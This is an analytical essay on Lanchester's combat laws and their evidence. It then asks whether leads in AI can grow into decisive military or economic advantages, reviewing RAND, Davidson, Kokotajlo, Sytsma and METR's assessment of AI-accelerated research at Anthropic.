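A lead in quality has a smaller effect than an equal lead in numbers. If both armies have 1,000 soldiers but one army's soldiers kill a ninth (about 11 per cent) more enemies per hour, that army ends with about 316 survivors. Numbers are squared in the formula because an extra soldier both adds to his own side's fire and gives the enemy one more person to kill, whereas better aim only adds to the fire. If the soldiers were also a ninth harder to kill, the effect would be the same as having a ninth more soldiers, and about 436 would survive.

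An army half the size of its enemy therefore needs soldiers who are four times as effective to match it. In MacKay's example, an army whose soldiers are three times as effective loses to an army twice its size, and half of the larger army survives.

### The linear law

In a narrow pass, only the soldiers at the front can fight. If fifty from each side fit, the number waiting behind them doesn't affect the fighting. Two armies of equal quality then lose soldiers at the same rate, so an army of 1,000 that wipes out an army of 900 has 100 survivors. Lanchester thought hand-to-hand combat in ancient battles worked like this.

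Artillery that fires blindly into an area gives the same result for a different reason. The number of soldiers a shell kills depends on how many happen to be there, so each army's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's. If both armies occupy areas of size S:

dA/dt = −bAB/S and dB/dt = −aAB/S

Dividing as before gives a dA = b dB, so aA − bB stays constant. An extra soldier adds fire but also makes each enemy shell more likely to hit someone, which cancels half the benefit. Numbers and quality now count equally, and a force of 1,000 that leads by a ninth in either wins with 100 survivors.

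This table gives the share of the winning army that survives if the other fights to the last soldier:

| Lead | In numbers, square law | In quality, square law | In either, linear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 14% | 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 30% | 22% | 5% |
| 11% | 44% | 32% | 10% |
| 25% | 60% | 45% | 20% |
| 100% | 87% | 71% | 50% |

Under the square law, the share of the larger army that survives rises most steeply just past parity. A 1 per cent lead in soldiers raises it from zero to 14 per cent, while increasing the lead from 25 to 100 per cent adds only another 27 percentage points.

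Most armies retreat long before they are all dead, which keeps the gap much smaller. If the army of 900 withdraws after losing 30 per cent of its soldiers, it has 630 left and the larger army has 766, so the larger army's advantage has grown only from 11 to 22 per cent. A small lead in numbers is therefore most valuable against an enemy that can't or won't retreat.

The sides can also influence which law applies. MacKay gives the example of tanks that spread out and hide at the edge of a wood. They can aim at the enemy in the open, but the enemy has to fire blindly into the trees.

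### Fighting a divided enemy

A slightly smaller army can win under the square law if it fights the enemy one part at a time. Suppose the 900 soldiers fight the army of 1,000 as two separate groups of 500. The first fight leaves √(900² − 500²) ≈ 748 of the 900, and the second leaves √(748² − 500²) ≈ 557. The smaller army wins with more survivors than the larger one would have had in a single battle.

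Under the square law, splitting an army into N equal parts that fight one after another divides its fighting strength by N. Lanchester applied his equations to Nelson's tactics at the Battle of Trafalgar (1805), where the British fleet cut through the enemy's line. Under the linear law, dividing the enemy gains nothing. If 900 soldiers fight 1,000 equally effective ones in two successive groups of 500, they kill the first 500 and then 400 of the second group before they are wiped out, leaving 100 enemy survivors.

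### When luck decides

The equations treat losses as a smooth flow, which works badly for small forces. Kearney and Martin (2019), in *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat*, analyse a version in which soldiers die one at a time and chance decides which side loses the next one. The side with more firepower at that moment is more likely to make the kill. Their approximation gives the larger side these chances of winning when quality is equal:

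| Forces | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 against 9 | 65% | 59% |
| 100 against 90 | 89% | 77% |
| 1,000 against 900 | more than 99.9% | 99% |

The lead is 11 per cent in each row, but luck matters less in larger battles, as it does in longer series of games. Under the square law, the decisiveness in Tullock's contest formula is about 6 with ten soldiers a side and about 20 with a hundred.

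Luck also changes the outcome when forces are equal. In the smooth equations, two equal armies of 1,000 destroy each other completely. In the version with chance, one side gets ahead by luck and the square law enlarges its lead, so the winner has about 187 survivors on average.

### Do real battles follow the laws?

The square law's best-known success is the battle for Iwo Jima, a Pacific island that American marines captured from Japan in 1945. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the tests. Engel reported in 1954 that the square law fitted daily records of American troop strength, and Samz confirmed this in 1972 with other records. In 2022 Stymfal found that the square law accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the data. But the linear law accounted for 90 per cent, and a third law, in which an army's losses depend only on its own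 size, accounted for 94 per cent. The battle also fitted Lanchester's assumptions unusually closely, because the Japanese garrison could get no reinforcements and fought almost to the last man.

Researchers have had much less success fitting the laws to other battles. Hartley and Helmbold could not establish the square law with data from the Inchon–Seoul campaign of 1950, in the Korean War. Lucas and Turkes tested the laws on the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 and the 1943 tank battle at Kursk, both of which have detailed daily records. The basic laws did not fit the Kursk data even when researchers split the battle into phases or gave different weights to different weapons. The killing rates, which the laws treat as constant, seemed to change from day to day.

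Some researchers estimate the power to which numbers should be raised from battle data, instead of assuming it is two or one. MacKay reports that the best values vary enormously between battles and with how researchers count the forces. One of Hartley's analyses, which covers a range of battles, implies a power of about 0.7. With that value, numbers count for less than quality, and 1,000 soldiers against 900 would leave only about 23 survivors.

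In the Royal Air Force's journal *Air Power Review*, Horwood, MacKay and Price reported that air battles do not follow the square law either, even though Lanchester had aerial combat in mind. In the campaigns they studied, attack and defence followed different patterns, while Lanchester's equations treat the two sides alike. Earlier work by Johnson and MacKay on the Battle of Britain gave similar results.

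*Lanchester equations have been weighed*, from the Dupuy Institute, is the harshest assessment of the laws. The institute, which collects data on historical battles, lists nine tests on land combat since 1975, including those by Hartley and Helmbold and by Lucas and Turkes. None established the square law, and the linear law did little better. All nine used data that the institute had developed, so they are not fully independent. The institute also says that no test on real data has shown the laws to apply on land, but Iwo Jima is a counterexample.

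Its broader complaint, that modellers know very little about how real combat works, drew a published rebuttal from Alt, Morey and Larimer in 2018, as the Dupuy Institute itself reports. MacKay defends the law by arguing that it describes constant, chaotic slaughter in which nobody can keep accurate daily records, whereas battles with good records tend to consist of many small, different engagements. He also notes that tactics instructors value the equations for making students think about how the conditions of a fight affect its result.

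This is a fair defence of the equations as a teaching tool, but it gives no reason to trust their predictions. If the law holds only where nobody can measure it, a planner can't know when to rely on it.

More flexible models fit better. Liang and colleagues predicted each day's losses at Kursk and Iwo Jima from the days before. At Kursk, the square law did worse than assuming that every day's losses would equal the average. Their model did better in both battles, but it predicts an army's losses from that army's own recent strength, without using the size of the enemy. In its simplest form, it predicts that an army will lose the same percentage tomorrow as it lost today. The model may forecast losses well, but it can't show whether 10 per cent more soldiers would have changed the result.

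### RAND's case for quantity

Doubts about the square law affect current military advice. A January 2026 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examines how AI could affect the contests between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and attack and defence in computer networks. The report, Burdette and co-authors' *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommends that American forces use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, local initiative and secure computer systems.

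The argument for mass starts with the Me 262, the German jet fighter of the Second World War. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, RAND considers it roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. Under the square law, Mustangs outnumbering the jets three to one would cancel that advantage, because 3² = 9. RAND thinks 9 to 1 is probably about the best any air force could achieve against a capable enemy.

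The study then considers 300 autonomous fighters with the same 9 to 1 advantage against 950 cheaper drones. The drones' fighting strength is 950² = 902,500 and the fighters' is 9 × 300² = 810,000, so the drones win with about 304 left. The fighters shoot down about 646 drones and lose all 300 of their own aircraft, or about two kills per loss. A 9 to 1 advantage means nine kills per loss only when the numbers are equal, so any estimate of quality from combat records has to account for how many aircraft each side had.

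Robotic aircraft could make such numbers affordable. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a drone similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie. The drone would need no ejection seat or life support, and an air force could store it for years like a missile instead of flying it regularly to train pilots. In the past, the side that relied on numbers had to spend more in total to overcome better aircraft, but with robots it might spend less.

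That conclusion depends heavily on the square law. Suppose crewed fighters have the full 9 to 1 advantage and robots cost 4.7 times less. The table shows how many robots it would take to match 300 fighters if numbers counted to a different power:

| Power of numbers | Robots needed | Cost compared with the fighters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | 900 | 64% |
| 1.5 | 1,300 | 92% |
| 1 (linear law) | 2,700 | 191% |
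| 0.7 (Hartley's battles) | 6,900 | 491% |

The robots are the better buy only if the power is above about 1.4. RAND's 950 drones need an even higher power, above 1.9, to beat the 300 fighters. Under the linear law, the fighters would win with 194 aircraft left. Horwood and colleagues' finding that air combat does not follow the square law is therefore a serious problem for the example, although the case for drones would be much stronger if the fighters' advantage in quality were smaller.

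The Strategist's *Geek of the week*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, discusses an earlier RAND analysis of an air war with China in which the side with more aircraft overcame a 27 to 1 disadvantage in quality. Under the square law, overcoming that disadvantage takes just over five times as many aircraft. According to the article, the choice between better and more aircraft depends on what each costs. If the square law holds, 1 per cent more aircraft is worth about as much as a 2 per cent improvement in quality, so an air force should buy whichever is cheaper.

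RAND's findings on hiding also complicate its argument for mass. ScienceBlog describes "fog of war machines", AI systems that would coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and troop movements to confuse the enemy. Combining data from many sensors into one picture is so computationally hard that even a very capable AI might not do it in time. If both sides hide well, each has to fire without knowing exactly where its targets are, and the battle moves towards the linear law, under which mass gives less of an advantage.

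Decoys draw fire but can't return it, so they are worth about half as much as real weapons. In MacKay's formula for mixed forces, fighting strength is the square of the total number multiplied by average effectiveness. Adding 1,000 decoys to 1,000 drones doubles the number and halves the average, so fighting strength doubles. Adding 1,000 more drones instead would quadruple it. In this example, decoys add more fighting strength per dollar if each costs less than a third as much as a drone.

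Concentrating a force can also be dangerous. Jensen (2026) argues in *The Art of Swarming* that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made massing troops deadly, but that drone swarms could make attacks possible again if commanders have a clear plan for using them.

When drones arrive all at once, losses may depend on how many the defence can stop at a time, a limit that Lanchester's equations leave out. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* combines his laws with Wayne Hughes's salvo equations for missile battles between ships. In Hughes's equations, only missiles that get past the defence cause damage. A defence that can stop 100 drones at a time takes no hits from a swarm of 100 but ten hits from a swarm of 110. Near that limit, a small lead in numbers can matter even more than under the square law.

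### Does a lead in AI count as numbers or as quality?

Under Lanchester's laws, additional copies of an AI model add to the size of a force only if each controls a separate weapon that can fire independently and that the enemy has to destroy separately. The United States has more computing capacity than China and could run many more copies, but if both countries had the same number of drones, the extra copies would have no drones to control. They might still help by planning operations or designing weapons, which would improve the quality of the force rather than its size.

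MacKay warns against counting 20 tanks as 600 soldiers because each is "worth" 30. If the army also has 1,000 soldiers, this method gives a total of 1,600. Squaring that total overstates the army's fighting strength by 57 per cent, because the enemy has to destroy only 1,020 units. A planner who counts one highly capable AI-piloted aircraft as ten ordinary ones makes the same mistake.

A modest lead in AI could take several forms. Suppose two countries spend the same amount on drones and would otherwise have 1,000 each, and the square law holds:

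| What the lead in AI does | Effect on fighting strength |
|---|---|
| Makes each drone a tenth cheaper, so the country buys a ninth more | +23% |
| Improves each drone's rate of kills by a ninth | +11% |
| Improves its rate of kills by a ninth and makes it a ninth harder to hit | +23% |

AI could also turn support staff into fighters. Suppose an army has one support company for every three that fight, and AI takes over all the support work and does it equally well. If the support companies then joined the fighting, the army would have a third more fighters and, under the square law, 78 per cent more fighting strength.

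These leads in numbers have their full effect only if the extra weapons reach the same battle at the same time, find targets there, and fail independently of one another. If every drone runs the same software, an enemy who finds one way to jam or deceive it may disable the whole fleet.

A very large lead in quality can prevent the enemy from using its numbers. MacKay considers a small, technologically superior force surrounded by so many enemies that it always has targets, while the enemies can't all fire at once. Suppose 100 such soldiers, each 50 times as effective as an enemy, face 1,000. Under the square law, the 1,000 win with about 700 survivors. But if only one enemy at a time can fire at each superior soldier, only about 82 of the 1,000 are left by the time 50 of the 100 have died. A force with overwhelming quality can therefore win where the square law predicts defeat, but a lead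 of a few months in AI might not produce an advantage close to fiftyfold.

AI may have its greatest effect through command. If AI lets an army find an isolated part of the enemy force and concentrate against it before help arrives, the army gains the same kind of advantage as the 900 soldiers who fought their enemy one half at a time. Even so, RAND expects local commanders to keep much of their independence, because they will still know things that headquarters does not, even if headquarters has better AI.

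Benchmark scores don't measure any of these effects. A model that can complete tasks twice as long does not necessarily hit twice as many targets, and a drone may have too little onboard computing power to run the best model. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that winning a race in AI doesn't guarantee a military benefit unless a country has a way to convert its lead into one.

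Even the country with the best AI models can be slow to turn them into military capability. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks that the American armed forces must overcome before they can adopt AI widely. If a country takes two years to put a new model into thousands of drones, a rival that is three months behind in AI but needs only one year will finish first.

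## Leads that feed their own growth

A three-month lead in AI is easy to waste during two years of military procurement, but a lead that kept growing would matter more. Some researchers expect leads to grow because AI can help develop better AI, and an economy with better AI can afford more of it. Whether this feedback widens a lead depends on how each side's growth rate changes as that side gets bigger.

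### Three kinds of growth

Suppose two economies produce 1.05 and 1.00. If both grow by 3 per cent a year, their ratio stays the same. If the leader grows by 4 per cent and the follower by 3, the ratio rises by about 1 per cent a year.

In the simplest case of superexponential growth, the growth rate is proportional to output, so an economy twice the size grows twice as fast:

dY/dt = kY², which gives Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

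With k = 0.03, the follower starts out growing at 3 per cent a year and the leader at 3.15 per cent. The table shows the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's in each case.

| Years | Both at 3% | 4% against 3% | Growth rate proportional to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 16.7 (t = 0.5/k) | 1.05 | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| 30 (t = 0.9/k) | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.9 |
| 31.7 (t = 0.95/k) | 1.05 | 1.43 | 21 |

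For the first half of the period, the superexponential leader gains less than a leader with a steady extra percentage point of growth. After 30 years, the superexponential leader produces 19 and the follower 10. Twenty months later, they produce 420 and 20.

No real economy can stay on this curve, because the formula gives the leader infinite output shortly after the last row of the table. By then its output would already be doubling every two weeks, but factories, power stations and robots take time to build, so the growth rate has to stop rising at some point.

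The size of the ratio by then depends on the lead in time, which stays constant. The follower always reaches a given level of output 19 months after the leader. If output can never double faster than once every d months, both economies eventually grow at that maximum rate, and the ratio settles at 2^(19/d). That is 1.7 if output can double every two years at best, 3 if it can double every year, and about 80 if it can double every three months.

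When companies grow exponentially at different rates, figures for the whole industry can look like superexponential growth. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, even if neither company's own rate rises.

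### Could one country outgrow the world?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. For decades countries have grown roughly exponentially, with output doubling about every 30 years, so the American economy could stay eight times the size of the British one. AI and robots that can do all human work would change this. A country could spend its output on building more of them, they would produce more output, and growth would become superexponential. Davidson calls the argument speculative and notes that most economists don't expect such AI to speed up growth much.

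Trade is a serious objection to the idea that a country's lead feeds its own growth. If countries trade freely, each one's growth depends on their combined output, so they all speed up together and the ratios between their outputs stay the same. A leader would have to stop trading to pull away, and the others could still trade among themselves. The United States, for example, produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the other countries would together form a larger economy and would outgrow it.

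The leader therefore needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The American share is 25 per cent, so it can't rise eightfold, but the ratio of American output to everyone else's could, from 1:3 to 8:3. That would give the United States 73 per cent of world output, close to Davidson's own figure of about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

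If growth is superexponential, meaning that the growth rate rises as output rises, a group with 60 per cent of output would be years ahead of a group with the other 40 per cent. If the smaller group starts at 3 per cent annual growth, it is 11 years behind the larger group on the same growth curve. Even if output never doubles faster than every two years, the larger group ends up producing 98 per cent of the total.

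No country makes everything it needs, so a leading country that stopped trading would lose output. Semiconductors, for example, depend on production steps in many countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third, which would leave the leader's share of world output unchanged. If output then doubled every year, the leader would regain its earlier output in about 19 months (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 years). It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of leaving to negotiate terms that let it pull ahead.

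A majority might also hesitate to leave a minority behind because doing so would set a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal members leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this risk would deter a single country, whose government can stop parts of it from breaking away, or a group with a shared ideology.

Davidson gives more weight to the copying of technology, and concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a concerted effort to prevent copying.

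A country could also outgrow the others by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest of the solar system would dominate economically. But if a country with 60 per cent of world output could take only 60 per cent of those resources, expanding into space would preserve its lead but not increase it. Davidson does not know whether the first to arrive could take nearly everything.

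### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

Davidson's argument applies only to a country with most of the world's output. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage with much less output, even if progress were gradual. He started from a prediction by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the future will be like the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

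He then estimated that a country would have needed a lead of about 30 years during the industrial revolution to conquer everyone else. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910. On an imaginary Elo scale for nations, he put Germany's lead at about 400 points, which would mean a 91 per cent chance of winning. A lead of three years should be enough if everything happens 10 times faster, and about four months if it happens 100 times faster.

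To explain how a project could get that far ahead, he used a simple model. Each project makes discoveries at its own rate and either publishes them or keeps them secret. Everyone can use the published ones, so the projects differ only in their secret ones. If the leading project makes secret discoveries even slightly faster than the runner-up, the gap between them will keep growing, even if the rest of the world combined makes more discoveries than the leader. He added that the gap will grow much faster if discoveries also speed up research.

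His conclusion depends on a lead in time, but the gap that feedback quickly widens is in the number of discoveries, a flaw he acknowledged in his later review. Projects on the same accelerating curve stay the same time apart, like the two cars in that review.

The rest of the argument holds in a weaker form. A constant lead in time becomes more valuable as progress speeds up, so a project that is six months ahead may not need to extend its lead. Kokotajlo wrote that six months would then be like 15 to 150 years of the industrial revolution, but at Christiano's range of 10 to 100 times the speed, it would be like 5 to 50 years. To reach Kokotajlo's threshold of 30 years, a six-month lead needs progress to be 60 times faster. A three-month lead needs it to be 120 times faster, which is outside Christiano's range.

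The threshold is also a guess by someone who says he is not a historian. The army of 1939 had thousands of tanks and aircraft built using its 30 years of progress. An AI project would have to turn its discoveries into something comparable before its rivals made the same discoveries.

### RAND's model

In the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models when a temporary lead in AI closes and when it grows by itself. In the study, a lead becomes a decisive economic advantage when feedback widens it until the follower can do nothing to restore the balance in time.

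The model tracks three gaps between a leading and a following bloc. T is the gap in the quality of their technology, D the gap in how widely they use AI, and H the gap in hardware. All three are logarithms, so zero means equality, 0.05 a lead of 5 per cent and 4.6 a hundredfold lead. Each gap changes every year by these amounts:

T′ = φ + aT + βD

D′ = ξ + ρT + bD − τ × (D − H, if D is larger than H)

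H′ = ψ + μY + cH

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which fades after 3 to 24 months. The coefficients a, b and c (Sytsma writes them as λ with subscripts) determine how each gap changes on its own. A negative value means the gap shrinks as the follower catches up. At a = −0.14, for instance, a technology gap halves in five years. A positive value of a means better AI helps to create even better AI, so the technology gap grows on its own.

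The other coefficients link the gaps. A bloc that uses more AI learns from it and improves its technology (β), while better technology encourages wider use (ρ). Higher income pays for more hardware (μ). If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware allows, the shortage holds it back (τ), and it learns only from the AI it can run. The income gap Y equals T + D if investment adjusts quickly and hardware is plentiful.

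Once the head start has faded, the gaps close only if

a + b < 0 and ab > βρ

If a and b are negative, ab measures how strongly the follower catches up, and βρ measures how strongly technology and use reinforce each other. A lead can therefore grow even if AI does not improve itself, as long as the leader learns from using AI faster than its rival catches up. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

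A shortage of hardware replaces these conditions with

a + c + μ < 0 and a(c + μ) > βμ

The feedback now runs from income to hardware, to use, to technology, and back to income. The table applies both pairs of conditions to Sytsma's four example scenarios.

| Scenario | a | b and c | β | ρ | μ | Plenty of hardware | Hardware shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress hits a wall | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Gap closes | Gap closes |
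| Stable gap | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | Gap grows | Gap closes |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Gap grows | Gap grows |
| Intelligence explosion | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | Gap grows | Gap grows |

In the stable-gap scenario, a chip shortage changes the outcome because the leader can't use its better technology widely enough to learn from it. The gap still takes about 32 years to halve. In the flywheel scenario, the leader overcomes the shortage by buying more hardware with its extra income.

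### What produces the hundredfold gaps?

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values for the coefficients. Investment followed productivity quickly in half the runs and slowly in the other half.

| Head start | Gaps close (fast / slow investment) | Hundredfold income gap within 20 years (fast / slow) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
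| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

In the remaining runs the gap grew, but slowly. After 20 years, the leader's income was on average only 30 per cent higher than the follower's.

AI that improves itself (a above zero) was present in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. But most of this result follows from the model's assumptions. Sytsma drew a evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and every run with a positive a is unstable, because b is always negative and ab can then never exceed βρ. So the choice of range alone made the gap grow in about 62 per cent of the runs (0.50/0.80).

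About 2,500 runs must have had a positive a, meaning self-reinforcing progress, and 1,942 of them (78 per cent) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 (about 5 per cent) did. Someone who puts the chance of self-reinforcing progress at 20 per cent, instead of the model's 62, should therefore expect a hundredfold gap about 20 per cent of the time, not 51.

The upper limit of 0.50 is also questionable. Sytsma takes it from estimates of how much AI could speed up software research. AI software now improves twofold every six months, or by about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. If automation quadrupled this rate, half of the extra progress mattered for technology as a whole, and the leader kept a quarter of that half as a lasting advantage, the lead would grow by 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53 a year.

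This calculation assumes that only the leader automates its research. It also gives the speed at which the gap grows, whereas a should measure how much that speed rises as the gap gets larger. The two are equal only when T equals 1, which is when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. A fixed 0.53 a year would be unequal exponential growth, in which the lead does not feed its own growth. It would still produce a hundredfold technology gap in about nine years if it lasted.

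The head starts are also large, so the simulations are weaker evidence about small leads than their results suggest. A one-year head start at the average value of φ puts the leader's technology 65 per cent ahead, and a two-year head start at the largest value puts it seven times ahead. If the logarithm of the gap grows at a constant rate, that rate must be about 11 per cent a year for a 65 per cent lead to become hundredfold in 20 years, and about 23 per cent for a 5 per cent lead.

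Sytsma acknowledges that nobody has evidence for some of the coefficients, including β and ρ, and drew both from the range zero to one. Their average product is 0.25, more than twice the largest value that ab can take when a and b are both negative (0.30 × 0.36 ≈ 0.11). Most runs therefore start unstable even without self-improving AI, unless a hardware shortage prevents this. Sytsma also notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would stop growing at some very large size. The percentages are therefore not real-world probabilities.

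The model is more useful for comparing mechanisms. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower takes strong measures against the leader's technology, learning and hardware once the leader's income is five times its own. These measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of runs without self-improving AI but in only 12 per cent of runs with it. Whether AI speeds up its own development is therefore the most important thing to find out.

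### Does AI speed up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

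Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is less certain than that interval suggests, and would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, does not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help (1 + 0.2 × 0.9).

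If the pace of overall AI progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better software. If only software progress has sped up, it must be roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving software requires both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress rises only with the square root of researchers' speed, so researchers must work roughly four to nine times as fast.

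Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the true figure may be about ten, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's employees informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. The two figures are close, but people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

AI may explain less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR says. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that faster researchers need more computing power to test their ideas, so Anthropic had a strong reason to buy it. Accounting for the added computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. For software to progress 2.5 times as fast, researchers would have to work 5.3 times as fast if research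 compute stayed the same, but only three times as fast if it doubled. Since the speed-up itself may have prompted Anthropic to buy more computing power, the feedback may still account for some of the effect of that purchase.

The assessment has other weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Most of the data concern tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

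A doubling of speed could also be a single step up to a faster exponential rate, which would not be superexponential growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit one jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with the same pace before and after. Including unreleased models makes this much less plausible and helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

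Whether the acceleration continues depends on two opposing forces. Better AI makes researchers faster, but they then use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra points out that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, because Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

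The evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is fairly strong, though the size of the speedup is uncertain. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain why it found one.

### Faster progress and wider leads

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so the result does not show that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. If one developer is four months ahead of another and AI then doubles the speed of research, the effect on the lead depends on which developer speeds up and when.

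| Who speeds up | Lead after a year, in months of progress at the old pace | Time the follower needs to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the same day | 4 | 2 months |
| Each when its own AI is good enough, four months apart | 8 | 4 months |
| Only the leader | 16 | 16 months |

If both developers get the same help at the same time, the follower closes the gap in half the time. If each has to build its own research tools, the leader gets further ahead in capability but stays four months ahead in time. The lead grows on both measures only in the last case, which is the case Sytsma's upper limit for *a* assumes.

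METR's figures are only weak evidence of which case is closest to the truth. When it included models from all developers, the speed-up was 1.4 times instead of 1.9, which could mean that Anthropic is accelerating more than the others. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, which would exaggerate its improvement, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

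OpenAI tied Anthropic's best model within eight days in November, so the public record does not suggest that Anthropic is pulling away from its closest rival. OpenAI may be getting a similar boost from its own AI, but METR's assessment covered only Anthropic. A comparable study of OpenAI would show whether the two companies are speeding up together.

Money could still separate developers whose models are equally good. A developer whose revenue grows tenfold a year can buy more computing power for experiments than one whose revenue grows three- or fourfold. If that difference in growth lasted, the slower-growing company would fall behind in research as well as revenue, and its lag in months would increase.

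## How rivals copy, combine and obstruct

A follower that can't match the leader's research may stay close by copying its results. Rivals can also join forces against the leader or damage its projects. These responses prevent dominance only if they work before the leader has used its lead. The best open-weight model is now about three months behind the best closed ones, so a response that takes a year may come too late.

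### How fast copying closes a gap

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a race in which the follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of the gap every month. In a simplified version, the leader's own research gains g points a month more than the follower's, copying removes a fraction δ of the gap G, and feedback from better AI adds a fraction a:

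monthly change in G = g + aG − δG

If δ is larger than a, the gap settles at g/(δ − a). The table assumes g is half a point a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Copying removes each month | Feedback adds each month | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | nothing | Settles at 5 points |
| 5% | nothing | Settles at 10 points |
| 10% | 5% | Settles at 10 points |
| 10% | 10% | Grows by half a point a month |
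| 5% | 10% | Grows faster and faster |

Here copying never lets the follower draw level, but it limits the lead as long as it works faster than the feedback.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models has stayed within limits so far. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, reports that it fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, equivalent to closing 13 per cent of the remaining gap every month. It widened again to about 9 points by November 2025, and a later comparison of Claude Fable 5 with China's Kimi K3 put it at 5. SCSP cautions that these scores can't separate the effect of copying from that of China's own engineering.

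Techniques spread fastest through publication. Google published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and anyone could use it at once. Hiring takes longer but also transfers unwritten know-how. Between the United States and China, hiring mostly helps the United States, which is in the lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that junior researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices, and that most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

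Theft could remove a lead overnight. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a spy needs only one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone to watch most AI companies. A thief who gets a model's weights has the finished model, but still needs chips to run it and does not learn how to build its successor.

### DeepSeek-R1 and distillation

In distillation, a company sends a stronger model many thousands of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A rival can start on the day a model is released, without seeing its weights.

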